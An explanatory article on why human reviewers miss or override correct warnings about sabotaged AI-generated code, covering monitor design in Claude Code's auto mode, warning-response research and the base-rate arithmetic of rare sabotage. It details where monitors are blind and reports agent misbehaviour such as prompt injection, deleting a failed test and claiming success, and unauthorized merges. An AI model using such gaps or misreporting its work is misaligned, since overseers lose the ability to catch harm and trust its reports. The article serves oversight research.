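# Why human reviewers ignore correct warnings about sabotaged AI-generated code

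## What has to happen for a warning to stop a harmful change

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to complete software tasks. Besides writing code, it runs commands, installs packages and fetches web pages. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using such agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

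Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards in the AI company's coding agent, lists four possible causes of harmful actions by agents. The agent may be overeager and take initiative beyond what the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a private test copy. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic had not seen in practice when it published the account. Sabotage is a change or action that deliberately harms the user's interests, whatever made the agent produce it. Planted instructions and hostile goals can lead to sabotage. Overeagerness and honest mistakes don't count as sabotage, though they can result in similar commands.

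Developers guard against sabotage with a monitor, an automated system that examines an AI agent's changes or actions and issues warnings, and a reviewer, the person who decides whether a change or action goes ahead. Sabotage can still get through if the monitor misses it or the reviewer approves it despite a warning. People have long dismissed correct warnings in hospitals, control rooms and web browsers, and much of what researchers know about the problem comes from those settings.

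### From proposal to decision

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a broken report in a company's billing software, and the agent's work includes something that would expose customer records. The harm could come from code that does nothing until the company deploys the new version, or from an action, such as a command that sends the records out as soon as it runs.

Claude Code's "auto mode" treats these cases differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for individual and team subscriptions from August of that year. The agent can read and search files unchecked, since neither action changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the developer can review those edits later in version control, which records every edit to the codebase. The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside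 the project.

That monitor is another language model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The monitor first does a quick yes-or-no check that leans toward blocking, then checks anything it flagged more slowly, with written reasoning. If the second check also flags the command, the software blocks it, and the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software switches to asking the user to approve steps by hand. Users approve 97% of such requests. A monitor can also attach a warning to the request or the finished code and leave every decision to the reviewer, in which case the warning stops a harmful change only if the reviewer acts on it.

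So the reviewer has two jobs. Code review means checking the code an agent has produced. Action approval means allowing or refusing a single step the agent asks to take, usually while the agent waits. Someone who reads the billing code very carefully may never learn about the command that copied the records, because the command need not leave any trace in that code. Conversely, a monitor like the one in auto mode does not examine harmful lines in the project's own files unless the agent tries to run them, so code review may be the only check on those lines.

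Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about both. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher or lower. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what has changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, such as reading passwords and other secrets, without close review. Only 20% of the whole sample kept or audited logs of what their agents did, which leaves few chances to find a bad approval afterward.

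### Four outcomes and two responses

For any one change or action, a monitor can produce four outcomes.

| | Monitor warns | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Correct warning | Miss |
| **Harmless** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people and machines pick out signals from noise. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) uses it to describe alarms. Harmful and harmless cases overlap in how suspicious they look, and the alarm needs a cutoff somewhere in the overlap. Lowering the cutoff catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms. Only a monitor that separates the cases better can catch more harm with fewer false alarms.

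Two rates summarize the table. The detection rate is the share of harmful changes that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that it flags. In Anthropic's published tests, the quick pass alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. Adding the slower pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, for a detection rate of 83%. The test set had only 52 overeager actions, so 17% is about nine. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out, which resemble sabotage more closely than overeager actions do. The share of warnings that are correct, called the predictive value, depends on both rates and on how common harm is.

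In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system: compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when no warning appears. In the billing example, a reviewer complies by refusing the flagged command, and relies on the monitor by approving an unflagged one without looking. Going ahead despite a warning is called an override.

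Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) point out in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that both terms describe behavior without specifying its cause. A reviewer might refuse a command because the warning seems credible, or because refusing is easier than investigating. Either behavior can also go too far. Drnec and colleagues call it over-compliance when a person accepts every alarm without confirming it, and over-reliance when a person stops watching because no alarm has sounded.

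Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance in 80 students, who judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. The students first worked alone, and the researchers calculated how much evidence each of them needed before rejecting a product. An automated aid then added a red or green cue. Compliance was the drop in the evidence a student needed after a red cue, and reliance was the rise after a green one. The two responses are not fully independent. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) found that compliance depended only on the accuracy of the warnings, but that reliance also changed with the accuracy of the warnings, when it should not have.

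### From a correct warning to a refusal

After the monitor correctly flags the command that would send out the customer records, the reviewer must notice the warning, read it, understand it, believe it, check it and act on it.

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists being noticed first among the requirements for an effective warning. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor) cites user studies in which some people had never noticed the lock icon that their browser showed for secure connections. The icon is a passive signal, which is easy to ignore. An active signal interrupts the task, and in the extreme case the user cannot continue without responding. A request for permission is active, but a line of warning text inside a request that looks like the fifty before it may be as easy to miss as the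 lock icon.

Reviewers have to pay attention to a warning long enough to take it in. In Cranor's account, understanding it then involves both grasping what it means and knowing what to do about it. A reviewer may see that a command sends data outside the company and still not know whether to refuse it, question the agent or call a colleague. Whether reviewers believe a warning depends partly on their experience with earlier ones, since false alarms make people less inclined to take the next warning seriously. Cranor suggests that experts may understand a complicated warning better than novices but also be more likely to second-guess it, sometimes wrongly. Programmers reviewing code seem to be at risk of this.

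To check a warning, the reviewer has to compare it with the command itself, the place the data would go, and what the task called for. Then the reviewer has to act, which requires a usable way to refuse and a willingness to accept the delay. Cranor argues that people who mind an interrupted task more than a security risk will tend to ignore the warning, even if they fully understood it.

Most of this sequence matches the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, a standard model from research on product labels and safety signs that Wogalter and colleagues introduced in 1999. *Preface to the Special Issue*, by Mayhorn and Wogalter, describes a version in which a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The receiver's attention must switch to the warning and stay there. Comprehension and memory come next, followed by beliefs and attitudes, then motivation, and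 possibly behavior. Surroundings also matter, including poor lighting, other text on the label and other people nearby. A code reviewer's surroundings include the unfinished task and whatever the agent has written about its own work.

C-HIP has no separate stage for checking whether a warning is correct, probably because it was developed for warnings like the label on a drum of solvent. Such a label is true of every drum of that solvent, so the reader only has to decide whether to take care. A monitor's warning is a judgment about one command, and it may be wrong. Reviewers should therefore comply with correct warnings and override false ones, rather than obey every warning, and they can tell which are correct only by checking.

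Cranor adapted C-HIP to computer security with two additions that matter here. The first is capability, or whether people can do what the warning asks. Designers sometimes ask for things people cannot do, and judging an unfamiliar change in a large codebase may be one of them. The second is interference, which occurs when an attacker or a technical fault blocks or distorts the warning. She offers the framework as a checklist rather than a strict sequence, because people skip and repeat steps. For example, a cautious reviewer might refuse a command after reading three words.

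Alarm fatigue and habituation are easy to confuse. Alarm fatigue is a weaker response to alarms after exposure to many of them, especially false ones. Habituation is a decline in attention to a stimulus because it repeats, whether or not it is accurate. *When information security depends on font size* notes that habituation can even affect a warning the person has never seen, if it resembles familiar notifications. The two problems call for different remedies. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of software alerts to clinicians, reasons that if uninformative alerts overload people, designers should cut those alerts. If repetition alone dulls the response, retiring old alerts or changing their appearance should help more.

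Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who call it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." A reviewer has two automated systems to follow, so the bias can lead them to refuse a harmless change because the monitor flagged it, or to dismiss a correct warning because they trust the agent. One plausible remedy is to ask reviewers to look at the evidence before they see either system's verdict.

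Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automation for their attention, which suggests that lighter workloads could help. Complacency does the most damage when the automated monitor misses a problem and gives no warning.

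### How much sabotage gets stopped

For sabotage that a warning stops, the arithmetic is a multiplication:

share stopped = detection rate × compliance with correct warnings

If a monitor flags 90% of sabotage and the reviewer heeds half of the correct warnings, together they stop 45% of it. Raising the detection rate to 99%, which might take a great deal of engineering, increases that share to 49.5%. Keeping the original monitor but getting the reviewer to heed 90% of correct warnings increases it to 81%. The share stopped can never exceed the smaller of the two rates, so a better monitor helps little when the reviewer ignores most warnings.

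To comply with a warning, a reviewer has to get through all six steps, and small losses at each step compound. If the reviewer succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given success at the previous one, about 53% of correct warnings end in a refusal. Combined with a monitor that catches 90% of sabotage, that stops roughly 48% of sabotage.

A reviewer's reliance on the monitor matters when the monitor misses sabotage. Suppose the reviewer catches a fifth of the sabotage that draws no warning. The monitor misses 10% of all sabotage, so this adds two percentage points to the 45%. A reviewer who relies completely on the monitor adds nothing. With a weaker monitor, the reviewer's own vigilance would matter much more.

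If the monitor blocked everything it flagged, the same 90% detection rate would stop 90% of the sabotage, but every false alarm would be blocked too. Evidence from other fields suggests that a human reviewer may not improve on this. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a series of studies in which people using an alarm distinguished signals from noise less well than the alarm would have alone. In their own experiment, students made too little use of an aid that was better at the task than they were, although telling them after each decision whether they had been right helped. However, half of the products in that experiment were faulty, and no one expects half of an agent's changes to be sabotage.

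Multiplying a monitor's detection rate by the rate at which reviewers act on its warnings gives the exact share of sabotage stopped only if both rates describe the same sabotage. A monitor may catch mostly blatant cases, which a reviewer would also find easy to confirm, or it may catch subtle ones that look innocent to a hurried reviewer even with a warning. Combining rates from different studies can therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

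## What people do when an AI agent proposes something harmful

In 2026, Anthropic and several researchers measured how people supervising AI agents respond to harmful proposals. Most of them presented the harm without a warning, so most of the figures measure how vigilant people are on their own and provide little evidence of whether they heed warnings.

### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

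Anthropic ran the largest controlled trial. Before making auto mode the default, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

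Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic adds that the monitor blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused just 6 that the monitor allowed.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
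| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the monitor blocked and about 5% of those it allowed. If either the monitor or the tester could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the monitor alone, because testers refused so few of the commands it allowed.

The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session went on, refusing about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The monitor's rate stayed flat. Habituation may explain the decline, but Anthropic does not report how it chose the moment of the swap or how many testers reached 50 requests. Testers who click quickly reach that number sooner, so part of the drop may have occurred because they made up more of the testers at that point.

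Testers had less to lose than developers because the project wasn't theirs, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. If so, 13.6% is too low for developers working on their own code. But the figure could also be too high, because people who know they are being evaluated are often more careful, and these commands were clearly dangerous, while sabotage can be harder to recognize. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, and its account of the trial omits how often the testers or the monitor stopped harmless commands. Without that information, the monitor's 89% is hard to interpret, since a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. However, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's separate tests, described above, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result.

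### Approval in everyday work

The 97% approval rate comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, outside the trial. In March 2026 Anthropic had put the figure at 93% and blamed "approval fatigue" for people's lack of attention. But a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who checked every request perfectly would still approve 99.9% of them.

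A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and users probably have opinions about how they want it done. Many rejections must mean only that the user preferred another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users spot harm. It does show that people will push back on an agent when a request gives them something to think about.

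Many users have also changed their settings to get fewer permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and some of these rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they make these decisions. Practitioners said they consider how risky and far-reaching the action is, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. How closely they look also depends on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. If a tool stops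 asking about actions its user always approves, it could keep allowing actions the user approved only because they were tired.

In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%. It was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, so developers do seem to look harder at some dangerous requests, but 21% still said they often approved those without close review. As mentioned above, careful reviewers of the agent's code did little better than the rest.

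Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or halt operations, also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more without looking, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate.

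Wu and colleagues suggest that experienced users may have shifted their attention from approving steps to watching the agent and interrupting it. In the survey, 57% said they watched its output and stepped in when needed. More had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). This kind of supervision might not catch an agent that does the task well but also does something harmful along the way.

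The survey cannot show whether any of those approvals let harm through. Approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review is often sensible, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as close review. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and implausibly fast responses.

Anthropic examined harm in real work using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than the trial, but users chose their own mode, and those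 who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagged sessions are also not typical, so neither percentage applies to ordinary use.

### When people expect some requests to be bad

People catch far more threats when they are looking for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect them. On average, they caught about two-thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

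The gap has several possible causes, and the two sets of results don't show how much each contributed. The players expected threats and saw them constantly, whereas the testers saw one in a long run of ordinary requests. The two groups also saw different commands. Finally, the players had chosen to play a game about agent security, which many found through a programmers' forum, so they probably knew more about the subject than most people.

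Players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, though with roughly ten decisions per run, that usually meant only three or four threats. Only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands, and some of the others who caught every threat simply blocked everything. There were also a few routine, harmless commands that players blocked about half the time. A person's detection rate, like a monitor's, means little without a false alarm rate, and a developer who refused that many safe commands at work would soon stop using the agent or stop checking it.

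Players missed 12% of the blatantly destructive commands but about a third of those that would expose credentials or send data out. They did worst on three threats where the log just above the request, rather than the command itself, showed what the command would really do. They missed these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that would send data out or run hostile code. Wauters takes this to mean that players weren't reading the log closely. If so, they might miss a warning printed there just as often.

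Within a run, players improved over the first few commands and then got worse toward the end. Wauters sees signs of fatigue but also suggests that people may have rushed their last few decisions because of the clock. Rushing seems at least as likely as fatigue, since a run has only ten commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in everyday tasks involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who had to approve or deny every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

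For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, letting eight go ahead and passing the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. Most of the requests these participants saw were therefore ones they arguably should have refused. They approved 46.1% of them, so they were no more suspicious than the people who had to decide on every action. The requests looked the same in both groups and described each action neutrally. This suggests that a monitor doesn't warn reviewers just by choosing which requests they see. If there is a reason for concern, the request probably has to state it.

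A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow such actions, forbid them or require the assistant to ask each time. The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about one of the seven overreaching actions, they approved it 66.8% of the time. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

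Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that decided everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the task but hurts no one. Only 21% let it post about the trip publicly. The money was imaginary, the sums were small and none of the actions was sabotage, so Yan's percentages measure how readily people approve a plausible extra step. The same people would probably approve something plainly hostile less often.

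### When the harm is in the code

Code review gives people more to examine and usually more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the remaining two it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions made clear that the checks covered only basic functions.

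Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would do little to find the bad approvals.

Most people who missed a defect had made some effort. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required check. In 23 tasks, the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and failed to see what it meant. So a reviewer can miss a defect by running the wrong check or by misreading the result of the right one. A warning that names the suspected fault could help reviewers choose the right check but might not help them interpret the result.

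More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Besides the feedback, practice on the tasks may have helped.

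When the failure was visible, participants readily identified the fault. This is some of the most encouraging evidence here about correct warnings, but the warning was unusually strong. It described the fault, and participants had to get a passing result before they could hand in their work. That makes it close to a hard stop, a warning that blocks an action and that people can't dismiss. People can evidently deal with a fault under those conditions, but the result is much weaker evidence of how they would respond to a warning they could close with one click.

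The extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

These defects were all ordinary errors in single functions. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. An agent or attacker trying to avoid detection would presumably choose defects like those with the lowest success rates.

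### When a correct warning appears

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of a reviewer facing a correct warning. The researchers recruited 303 people online to work with agents that, without the participants' knowledge, had been made to act against their users. Each person did three of nine realistic tasks, such as ranking job candidates, answering email or choosing a software library. Nearly every task contained real harm, so a warning about the agent was almost always justified.

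Each participant received one of three warnings. The weakest was a notice shown once at the start. The middle one was an icon with a short caution beside every reply from the agent. The strongest was an alert that appeared when the agent's output looked suspicious, halted the work and required the person to acknowledge it. Afterward, Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

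With the one-time notice, 8.6% of people noticed something wrong with the agent's work, compared with 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Fewer could say what the problem was: 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. Most people given the notice didn't register it, since only 24% recalled seeing it. The alert was much harder to miss, but most people who had it still reported nothing unusual.

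The alert helped most where its claim was easy to check. In a cover letter task, the rate of noticing rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, and in a web search task it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose less for travel booking, from 7.9% to 15%, and for email, from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of verification. An odd letter is easy to spot, but checking an itinerary takes work, and interrupting people doesn't make it easier. This explanation fits Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people often ran checks that could not have exposed the fault.

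The warnings also had an unwanted effect on trust. People who missed the harm often said that they trusted AI agents more after the session, and this was more pronounced with the reminder and the alert than with the one-time notice. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety," and another participant felt more confident in tools that someone was properly monitoring. They had taken the warning as evidence of a careful system. Someone who sees an alert, looks around, finds nothing wrong and carries on might conclude that the safeguards are working.

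Li and colleagues also report that people with the alert rated the experience most pleasant, and they argue that users value a protective interruption. But their table suggests that the most satisfied users were those the alert had failed to protect. Within the alert group, people who missed the harm gave an average rating of 4.59 out of 5, and those who noticed it gave 3.96.

These numbers are rough. Every group received some warning, so the study can't show how many people would have noticed the harm, or come to trust agents more, without one. A pleasant hour with a capable assistant might raise trust by itself. Participants also reported for themselves whether they noticed the harm. The sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation shortly after asking about it, so anyone who filled it in between tasks would have been on guard for the next one. The paper's text describes three groups of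 about 100, but its tables list 183 people with the notice and 60 with each of the stronger warnings. If the tables are right, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, and the 15% for travel booking is three people.

Small groups also weaken the paper's claim that technical experts are more susceptible. With the one-time notice, 6.8% of domain professionals noticed something wrong, compared with 9.6% of other users. The gaps under the other warnings were similarly small, and Li and colleagues report no significance test for any of them. Dissanayake and colleagues found instead that better programmers caught more defects. Both findings could be true, since finding a fault in code takes different knowledge from suspecting the agent that wrote it. But the evidence that expertise helps with code seems stronger than the evidence that it hurts.

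### Unnoticed harm and unheeded warnings

A reviewer who approves a harmful command that nobody flagged may do the same damage as one who overrides a correct warning, but the remedies differ. A better monitor helps only the first reviewer, because the second already had a warning.

| Study | How common harm was | Correct warning shown | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, trial | One command per session | No | Refusing unflagged harm |
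| Wauters | About 34% of commands | No, but players expected threats | Refusing unflagged harm |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | No | Refusing unflagged overreach |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 2 of 6 tasks | No | Finding unflagged faults |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, visible failures | 2 of 6 tasks | Yes, and participants could not skip it | Repairing a flagged fault |
| Li and colleagues | Nearly every task | Yes, at three strengths | Noticing harm after a warning |

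The survey by Wu and colleagues describes how people say they handle requests in general. It doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a reviewer who approves requests without close review could miss unflagged harm or a written warning.

Anthropic's 13.6% is therefore not the rate of compliance with correct warnings that the multiplication above needs, because the testers received no warnings. Their result applies instead to sabotage that a monitor misses, which only the reviewer can then catch. The relevant figure for that case is even lower, because the testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the monitor let through.

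Li and colleagues' 25% is closer to a compliance rate but still isn't one, because they asked what people noticed. Someone can notice a problem and go ahead anyway, or refuse out of caution without understanding it. Their result does show that a correct warning that interrupts people can leave most of them unaware that anything is wrong.

Anthropic's testers had no reason to treat the dangerous command differently from the fifty requests before it. A warning would have given them one, and more of them would probably have stopped to look. It is harder to guess whether they would have believed the warning.

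## Why most warnings about rare sabotage are false

Whether a reviewer should believe a warning depends on the monitor's predictive value, the share of its warnings that are correct. Developers usually describe a monitor by its detection rate and false alarm rate, and both can look excellent while most of its warnings are wrong. Harmless changes vastly outnumber sabotaged ones, so a monitor that flags nearly all of the sabotaged changes and only a tiny share of the harmless ones can still produce more false warnings than correct ones.

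### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 changes, of which 10 are sabotaged. The monitor flags 90% of the sabotaged changes and 2% of the rest. That gives 9 correct warnings and about 200 false ones, so only 4.3% of the warnings are correct.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. A change can draw a warning in two ways. Either it is sabotaged and the monitor catches it, which has a probability of base rate × detection rate, or it is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway, which has a probability of (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate. The predictive value is the first probability as a share of the total:

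predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

In the example, that is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.01998), or 4.3%.

Catching more sabotage barely raises the predictive value of the warnings. A monitor that caught all 10 sabotaged changes instead of 9 would raise it only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%, because only about 10 false warnings would remain alongside the 9 correct ones.

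The base rate matters just as much. The table keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Base rate | Predictive value, 2% false alarms | Predictive value, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% |

About half of a monitor's warnings are correct when its false alarm rate equals the base rate of sabotage times its detection rate. If one change in 10,000 is sabotaged and the monitor catches 90% of those, at least half of its warnings will be correct only if it raises no more than about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless changes.

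A warning that is probably false can still be informative. In the example, a flagged change is 43 times as likely to be sabotaged as a change picked at random. Only one of the roughly 9,800 unflagged changes is sabotaged, so a reviewer who assumes an unflagged change is not sabotaged will nearly always be right.

People tend to get this kind of problem wrong because they ignore how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

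Axelsson then applied the formula to software that monitors a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records, so two records in 100,000 are part of an attack. Even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a predictive value of only 66%. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that only slightly, to 58%. But if the site has 100 false alarms a day, the predictive value is about 2% at best. He concluded that such a system's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks.

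Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of intrusion detectors and found that several had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. He acknowledged that his traffic figures were assumptions. He also predicted that the problem would grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks. The same could happen with coding agents, because false alarms increase in proportion to the number of actions the agents take, whether or not sabotage increases as fast.

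Collision alarms in cars have a similar problem. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed analytically that even an alarm with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate will mostly sound when no collision is coming, because collisions are rare.

The result also depends on what counts as one case. Axelsson had to decide how many log records made up an event, and anyone measuring a coding agent has to choose whether to count single actions, finished changes or whole sessions. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action gives about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 100 harmless actions.

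Asking for more evidence before responding can raise the predictive value. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too expensive when few users are attackers, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flagged a change in the 10,000-change example, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, the formula would give a 67% chance of sabotage, up from 4.3%. Two monitors built on similar language models would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Waiting helps only if the software keeps the command from running in the meantime.

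### What is known about the base rate

Nobody has a good estimate of how often coding agents sabotage their users' work. The nearest figures describe other kinds of misbehavior.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the AI research organization Transluce. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model graded each session for two behaviors. "Overselling success" meant making overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an unfinished task done. "Monitor evasion" meant weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

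| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe monitor evasion** | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| **Severe overselling** | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Using 2% as the base rate of sabotage in the formula would be a mistake. Overselling is a false report about work that may be merely incomplete. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. The user was worse off for believing it, but the agent seems to have been trying to look successful rather than to do damage. Monitor evasion is closer to sabotage, since it included agents that merged code without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. But Zhang chose both overselling and monitor evasion as forms of "apparent success-seeking," in which an agent creates a false impression that things went well.

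The label "severe" doesn't establish intent either, because a session qualified if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malice, or had significant consequences. An agent that pushed unreviewed code to production could meet the definition without meaning any harm. The percentages are also per session, and one session can contain hundreds of actions, so the rate per action must be far lower unless the misbehavior runs through the whole session.

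The grader also has a false alarm rate, so the formula applies to it too. If it wrongly labeled even 1% of innocent SWE-chat sessions as severe, about half of the reported cases would be mistakes. Zhang designed the grading instructions to avoid such errors, and the near-zero results for Transluce's own sessions suggest that the grader rarely makes them, at least on that kind of work. If so, the gap between the two collections is mostly real, and a rate measured among one group of users may be badly wrong for another. Missed cases are harder to rule out, because an agent trying to sabotage a project would have reason to leave nothing suspicious in the transcript.

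Evidence from AI companies suggests lower rates of deliberate harm. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior includes cases where agents deleted remote branches of a codebase after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. The company attributes all three to overeagerness.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own staff's coding-agent sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, meant for cases such as an agent coherently scheming against the company. If the monitor catches half of such cases, finding none in ten million sessions would suggest a rate below about one in 1.7 million,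 but nobody knows what share it catches. Employees working on internal projects may also encounter fewer planted instructions than developers whose agents browse the open web.

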